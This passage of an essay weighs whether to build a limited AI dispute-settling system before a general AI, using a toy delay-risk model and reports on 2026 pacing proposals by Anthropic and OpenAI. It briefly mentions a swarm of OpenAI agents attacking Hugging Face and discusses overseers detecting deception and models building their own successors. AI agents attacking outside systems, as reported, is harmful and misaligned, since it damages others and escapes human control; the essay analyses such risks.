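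The objection is weaker against a dispute-settler than against many other precursors, because people can settle a dispute without solving the philosophical problem behind it. Ann and Ben can agree on who gets the piano even if they have different ideas of fairness. A more capable system that learned to ask people what they would accept would need less philosophy than one that worked out the right answer for them. But someone still has to decide whether Ann and Ben's daughter gets a say, and a system can't learn that from earlier settlements between couples without children.

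## Whether there is time to build the limited system first

Building a limited system to settle simple disputes takes time, and somebody else may finish a general AI in the meantime. The case for building the limited system first therefore depends on how much it would improve the later attempt at a friendly general AI and how long it would delay that attempt.

### A model of the delay

Suppose a team that tried to build a friendly general AI today would fail with probability 0.30. If it first built a limited system that settles disputes and learned from it, that probability would fall to 0.15, but the attempt would come *T* years later. During the delay, a less careful builder might build a general AI first, at a rate of 0.2 a year (an average wait of five years), and would fail with probability 0.5. These numbers are illustrative because nobody knows the real ones, and the model only helps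 to show which of them matter most.

Let *S* be the probability that nobody else gets there during the delay. With a constant rate of 0.2 a year, *S* = exp(−0.2*T*), and the total risk of failure is

0.5 × (1 − *S*) + 0.15 × *S* = 0.5 − 0.35*S*

With a delay of one year, *S* is about 0.82 and the total risk is about 0.21, well below the 0.30 risk of going straight ahead. With a delay of three years, *S* is about 0.55 and the risk is about 0.31, so the team would do slightly better without the precursor. The two plans are equally risky when 0.5 − 0.35*S* = 0.30, or *S* = 0.20/0.35, which gives a break-even delay of ln(1.75)/0.2, or about 2.8 years.

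| Change to the assumptions | Break-even delay |
|---|---|
| None | 2.8 years |
| Others arrive at a rate of 0.1 a year | 5.6 years |
| Others arrive at a rate of 0.5 a year | 1.1 years |
| The precursor only lowers the team's risk to 0.25 | 1.1 years |
| Others fail with probability 0.8 | 1.3 years |
| Others fail with probability 0.4 | 4.6 years |
| Others fail with probability 0.3 | No limit |

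In the last row, the team's rivals are no more likely to fail than the team would be today, so the team loses nothing by letting them go first. A team that distrusts its rivals has more reason to hurry, and if every team distrusts the others, they will all hurry.

Building the limited system first delays the team only from the day it could otherwise attempt a general AI. If nobody could build a general AI for another four years, a limited system that took three years would cause no delay in this model and would halve the risk. That may well have been the situation in 2011. But the LessWrong commenter was answering a request for plans in case seed AI turned out to be easy, and in that case other teams would probably build one soon.

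### Rivals who do not wait

In 2026, the leading developers were much less than five years apart. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes an estimate by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, that only a few months usually separate the leading US companies and that their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds 6–12 months. If the average wait for a rival were four months, the break-even delay would be about ten weeks, which is hardly enough to build a mediator and learn much from it. These are gaps between existing models, though, so they would matter this much only if the leader were already close to a general AI that could fail disastrously.

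In the model, rivals also keep their pace whatever the team does, which may be wrong if they are copying the leader. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. These developers can train on the outputs of US models (distillation), buy the same training data for less months later, and use methods that US companies have already shown to work.

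ChinaTalk uses an estimate that Chinese models are about seven months behind on average. US companies have roughly 16 times as much computing power, which should give them a lead of about 13 months, but distillation (training on the outputs of US models) seems to cancel about half of it. If US companies held their models back for another six months, Chinese companies would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the gap might not change much. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* adds that if US companies slowed down, the algorithms and models others could steal from them would also be less advanced.

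This is somewhat reassuring for a country that slows all its developers at once, but less so for a single company that stops to build a mediator, because the company's closest competitors have plenty of computing power and ideas of their own.

### Safe but not useful enough

Another objection is that a system limited enough to be safe can't do what people want a friendly AI to do. In *Safe AIs through engineering principles*, one participant compares AI to a nuclear reactor, which engineers design so that even a meltdown can't cause a nuclear explosion. A limited AI could likewise have deliberate bottlenecks. Its core might be a short program that scores the possible actions and picks the best, with no awareness and no ability to persuade people to release it.

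A critic replied that such an AI would be proportionately less useful. It could not stop other people from releasing a dangerous AI, and it would do less to cure diseases or protect the environment. The first participant thought limited systems could do all of this, only more slowly. The critic answered that people could also do it more slowly with slide rules and scratch paper.

A program that divides a couple's furniture can't stop a reckless developer on another continent. If a powerful AI stopped the developer by force, that wouldn't be a peaceful settlement. A dispute-settling system could help with this problem only by making an agreement between developers more likely.

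Work on the precursor could also bring general AI closer. In Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre sorts AI systems by their autonomy, generality and capability, and warns that pushing hard on any one of these tends to increase the others. A team training its mediator to predict when Ben will walk out may discover better ways to train models to predict and persuade people in general. In Omohundro's strategy, the purpose of the limited systems is to help build stronger ones. If published work on the mediator raised the rate at which others reach general AI from 0.2 to 0.3 a year, the break-even delay would fall from 2.8 years to 1.9.

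Building the precursor also occupies people who could work on something harder, such as how to tell whether a capable system is deceiving its overseers. Comparing the precursor only with an immediate attempt leaves this out. Suppose that a year of work on the harder problem would lower the team's risk to 0.10, while a year on the mediator would lower it to 0.15. The total risk would be about 0.17 in the first case and 0.21 in the second. Both are better than rushing, but the team should still leave the mediator to somebody else. The order claim therefore needs an argument that building a dispute-settler is a better use of the delay than the alternatives, and the LessWrong comment doesn't contain one.

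### Perfecting the theory first

The commenter proposed building a precursor first. The Singularity Institute, the research organisation that Yudkowsky helped to found, had an early plan to perfect the theory of friendly AI before building the AI. Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who both wrote about the risks of AI, criticised the institute's plan.

One weakness of the plan, under the delay model, is that somebody else could build a general AI before the theory is finished. Even if a perfect theory reduced the team's own risk to zero, the total risk would be 0.5 × (1 − *S*), which reaches 0.30 after about 4.6 years. If the theory took ten years, there would be an 86% chance that somebody else had already built a general AI, and the total risk would be about 0.43.

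Working out the theory of friendly AI first makes more sense if the first serious failure would be fatal and weaker systems would give no warning of it, because experiments would then help little. But an unfinished theory may be no use to a developer who is about to switch on a system. A team that runs out of time while working on a mediator at least has a list of ways real systems went wrong.

### General models came first

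Developers built very general language models without waiting for a perfect theory or a reliable system for settling disputes. *AI #196*, an issue of thezvi's weekly newsletter, reports that by late November 2026 Claude and Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann Hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics. It also reports that Anthropic had then used Claude to shorten the proof from 17.4 million lines of code to 76,000.

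Progress on disputes has been much less impressive. GPT-5 left almost half of the jersey disputes unsettled, which was not clearly better than having no mediator. According to Forethought, AI arbitrators can't yet handle conflicting digital evidence about real-world events, they may not have good enough judgement for important cases, and nobody can yet make them as verifiably neutral as a full version would need to be. A computer can't check whether Ann really paid Ben for his half of the car the way it can check a proof line by line.

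It is therefore too late to build a reliable dispute-settler before any general model, but there may still be time to build one before the far more capable systems that worried the commenter. The proposal was also about which systems to trust, and people can still extend trust in the order it suggested, starting with simple disputes. They could let a model mediate disputes over deposits before custody, and custody before borders, regardless of how good it already is at mathematics.

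Some of this work need not cause any delay. Forethought suggests running an AI arbitrator in parallel with an ordinary arbitration. The AI would see the same information and reach its own conclusion, but only the human arbitrator's decision would be binding. A developer could do this for a year while its other researchers continued their work. In the model, *T* would then be zero, though the developer would learn nothing about how people behave when they know that the AI's decision will bind them.

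### Tools in place of general agents

Aguirre would extend the delay much further. He wants humanity to stay away from systems that are highly autonomous, general and capable at once, and to build what he calls *Tool AI*, which people can control. Systems with only one of the three features worry him least, such as an auction bidding bot (autonomous), a small language model (general) or the Go program AlphaGo (very capable at one thing). Systems with two are more useful and more dangerous. He compares a tool to a chainsaw, which can hurt people but is not inherently unsafe the way a pet tiger is.

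A mediator that talks to people who have asked for help and then proposes a deal could be a tool in this sense, even if it runs on a fairly general model. The commenter's main design looks more like the tiger, because it finds disputes by itself, contacts people who haven't asked for help and is meant to become more intelligent.

For tools that act on their own, Aguirre wants a guarantee, meaning a numerical probability of failure and a reason to believe it. The mediator's 300 trials without a failure would provide such a number, but only for similar disputes.

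Aguirre thinks people would lose surprisingly little by doing without general AI. Narrow systems already outperform humans at some scientific tasks, and AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 1/100,000 of the computation used for GPT-4. Other advocates of narrow AI make the same case for self-driving cars, automated production and medicine. They add that a program like AlphaFold needs no model of itself in the world, so nothing leads it to seek power or protect itself. They also grant that many specialised systems might cost more to develop than one general system, and might together come to behave like a general system.

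This argument is stronger for work on proteins than for settling disputes. Aguirre notes that driving looks like a narrow task but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably. This is probably even more true of mediation. He nevertheless believes that current AI is "totally capable" of skilled and credibly neutral mediation, even between large groups whose members each talk to it directly. Forethought's list of missing abilities suggests that this is too optimistic for important disputes.

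Aguirre also argues that rushing could lead to more regret than waiting. If people wait until they can build general AI safely, almost everyone will still be able to enjoy its benefits later, whereas a disaster caused by haste would be permanent. He accepts that waiting would delay cures for diseases and that some of the people who need them would die in the meantime.

But this argument holds only if the others wait too. In the delay model, a team that waits forever while others arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year faces a total risk of 0.5, which is worse than rushing. Aguirre's plan therefore needs a rule that binds every developer. The commenter's plan needs such a rule less, because a delay of a year or so can be worthwhile even if nobody else waits.

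### Mediators that slow the race

The best reason to build a dispute-settling system quickly may be that it could help developers and governments agree to slow down AI development. Forethought thinks better coordination may be close to necessary for a safe transition to powerful AI, because competition will otherwise push developers to move as fast as possible.

In Forethought's design for negotiation, each party has an AI delegate that learns what the party wants, and the delegates communicate through a neutral system that can receive secrets without passing them on. Forethought accepts that parties will sometimes gain by misleading this system, as Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies, and aims to make such occasions rare or hard to recognise. Its design for arbitration lets people agree in advance to send disputes to an AI, which can release money held in escrow as soon as it decides.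 The loser can pay a small fee for a more thorough automated review, or a larger one to involve human auditors.

Its design for monitoring is the most relevant to a race. Two companies that have promised to pause could hire an AI auditor to examine one company's confidential records and answer an agreed list of questions, such as whether it has started a large training run. The other company would see only the answers, and the auditor would then delete the data. This addresses Fearon's problem of private information, since each company would otherwise have only the other's word. But Forethought warns that the security needed for high-stakes negotiation isn't possible today, and that monitoring must be very reliable.

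Even a modest effect on the race could change the result of the delay model. Suppose the team spends a year building a mediator, which then helps the team's rivals reach an agreement that cuts their arrival rate from 0.2 to 0.05 a year. After a total delay of three years, *S* is exp(−0.2 − 0.05 − 0.05), or about 0.74. The total risk is 0.24, compared with 0.31 without the agreement. The longer delay is then worthwhile, but only if the mediator persuades the rivals to slow down.

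Forethought recommends starting with low-stakes negotiations, such as what temperature to set an office thermostat to. It expects businesses to pay for faster and cheaper arbitration, while governments and diplomats will probably adopt such tools more slowly. Aguirre is less hopeful about markets and thinks neutral mediators will exist only if people set out to build them. Both may be right, since a company that profits from settling refund claims has no particular reason to build a system that two nuclear powers would trust.

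A more speculative hope is that small agreements between states will lead to larger ones. Suppose two rivals first let an AI verify a limit on one kind of weapon. If this works, each has more reason to trust the next agreement, and both save money they would have spent on an arms race. If AI systems could also enforce such agreements, they would remove the commitment problem that makes a rising power's promises hard to believe. Each new agreement would leave less to fight about, until most questions of military power were permanently settled.

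An AI that can hold two states to a treaty must control something that both of them fear, so it is no longer a limited system. The treaty's terms would favour whoever was strongest when the states signed, and leaders could use the arrangement to secure their own power at everyone else's expense. A country that expects to lose permanently may also prefer to fight while it still can. Success in settling disputes over thermostats won't show whether AI makes agreements easier more quickly than it raises the stakes, which is the question that matters.

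The same tools would help people coordinate against the public interest. Forethought mentions price-fixing, crime rings and coups, and worries that AI companies could collude. An agreement between developers to slow down would need to be open enough for outsiders to see that it was not a cartel.

### Pauses and pacing in 2026

Until 2026, one could only guess whether leading developers would ever slow down voluntarily. That September, after a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly. He proposed three steps:

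1. Each company gives independent evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei thought that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well. In the delay model, delays of one and two years give total risks of 0.21 and 0.27, so both would be worthwhile if they halved the risk of the later attempt.

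He also explained that he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. Testing them for such dangers would have been like studying human psychology "by performing experiments on bacteria". His argument supports learning from an earlier system before building a stronger one, but it counts against very weak precursors, such as a program that uses Adjusted Winner.

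Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, agreed in September that "we need to pace the frontier", according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. That month, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that the company called the pause a "real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards.

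Anthropic went further in November. It delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, although no incident had forced it to. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still called a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Anthropic had first sold shares to the public less than two weeks before it announced the delay, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so even a company with new shareholders can choose to wait. UA.News adds that smaller-scale research continued, which would make up for some of the lost time, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its security by January.

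Anthropic also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new model for research into the capabilities of the next one. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reports that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60–90 days, to stop models from developing their own successors without human involvement. If a company normally took 120 days to get from one model to the next, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 12% and a 90-day wait by 75%. The wait would slow development less if researchers could get almost as much help from the previous model during it.

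On the same day, OpenAI proposed limits of its own. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, want developers to agree on how intelligent AI may become and to put safeguards in place before each further step. This resembles the order claim, but OpenAI wants the criteria for passing the first threshold to focus on whether people can monitor a model, not on whether the model can settle a dispute.

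OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, together with other tests. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between eight equally likely options, so lower is better. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) concluded that such a limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down, because developers could game it. For example, they could build an extremely capable model that never uses the letter Z, which would presumably make it look worse at predicting ordinary text. The limit would also miss progress from later stages of training.

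*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, objects that Anthropic is still racing towards superintelligence to set a good example, and that this encourages others to race too. Other companies did not stop either. A newsletter reported that OpenAI released two new models, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, in November, a few weeks after its pause. The same newsletter praised Google's new Gemini Neon.

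Voluntary delays are therefore possible, but the only one with a published length lasted six weeks. Amodei thinks only a law can make every company comply. AI Futures Project believes the US government could already require US companies to slow down, and that this would take little time to set up. As of early December 2026, Amodei's legal limits and OpenAI's thresholds were still proposals.

A six-week delay gives a company time to fix security holes, but not to learn much from an AI that settles disputes. Checking whether two neighbours still keep their agreement after six months takes six months, even if the AI mediator is ready on the first day. A developer that wanted this evidence before its next big training run would have to start collecting it well before the run was due, or delay the run for about four times the six weeks Anthropic planned.
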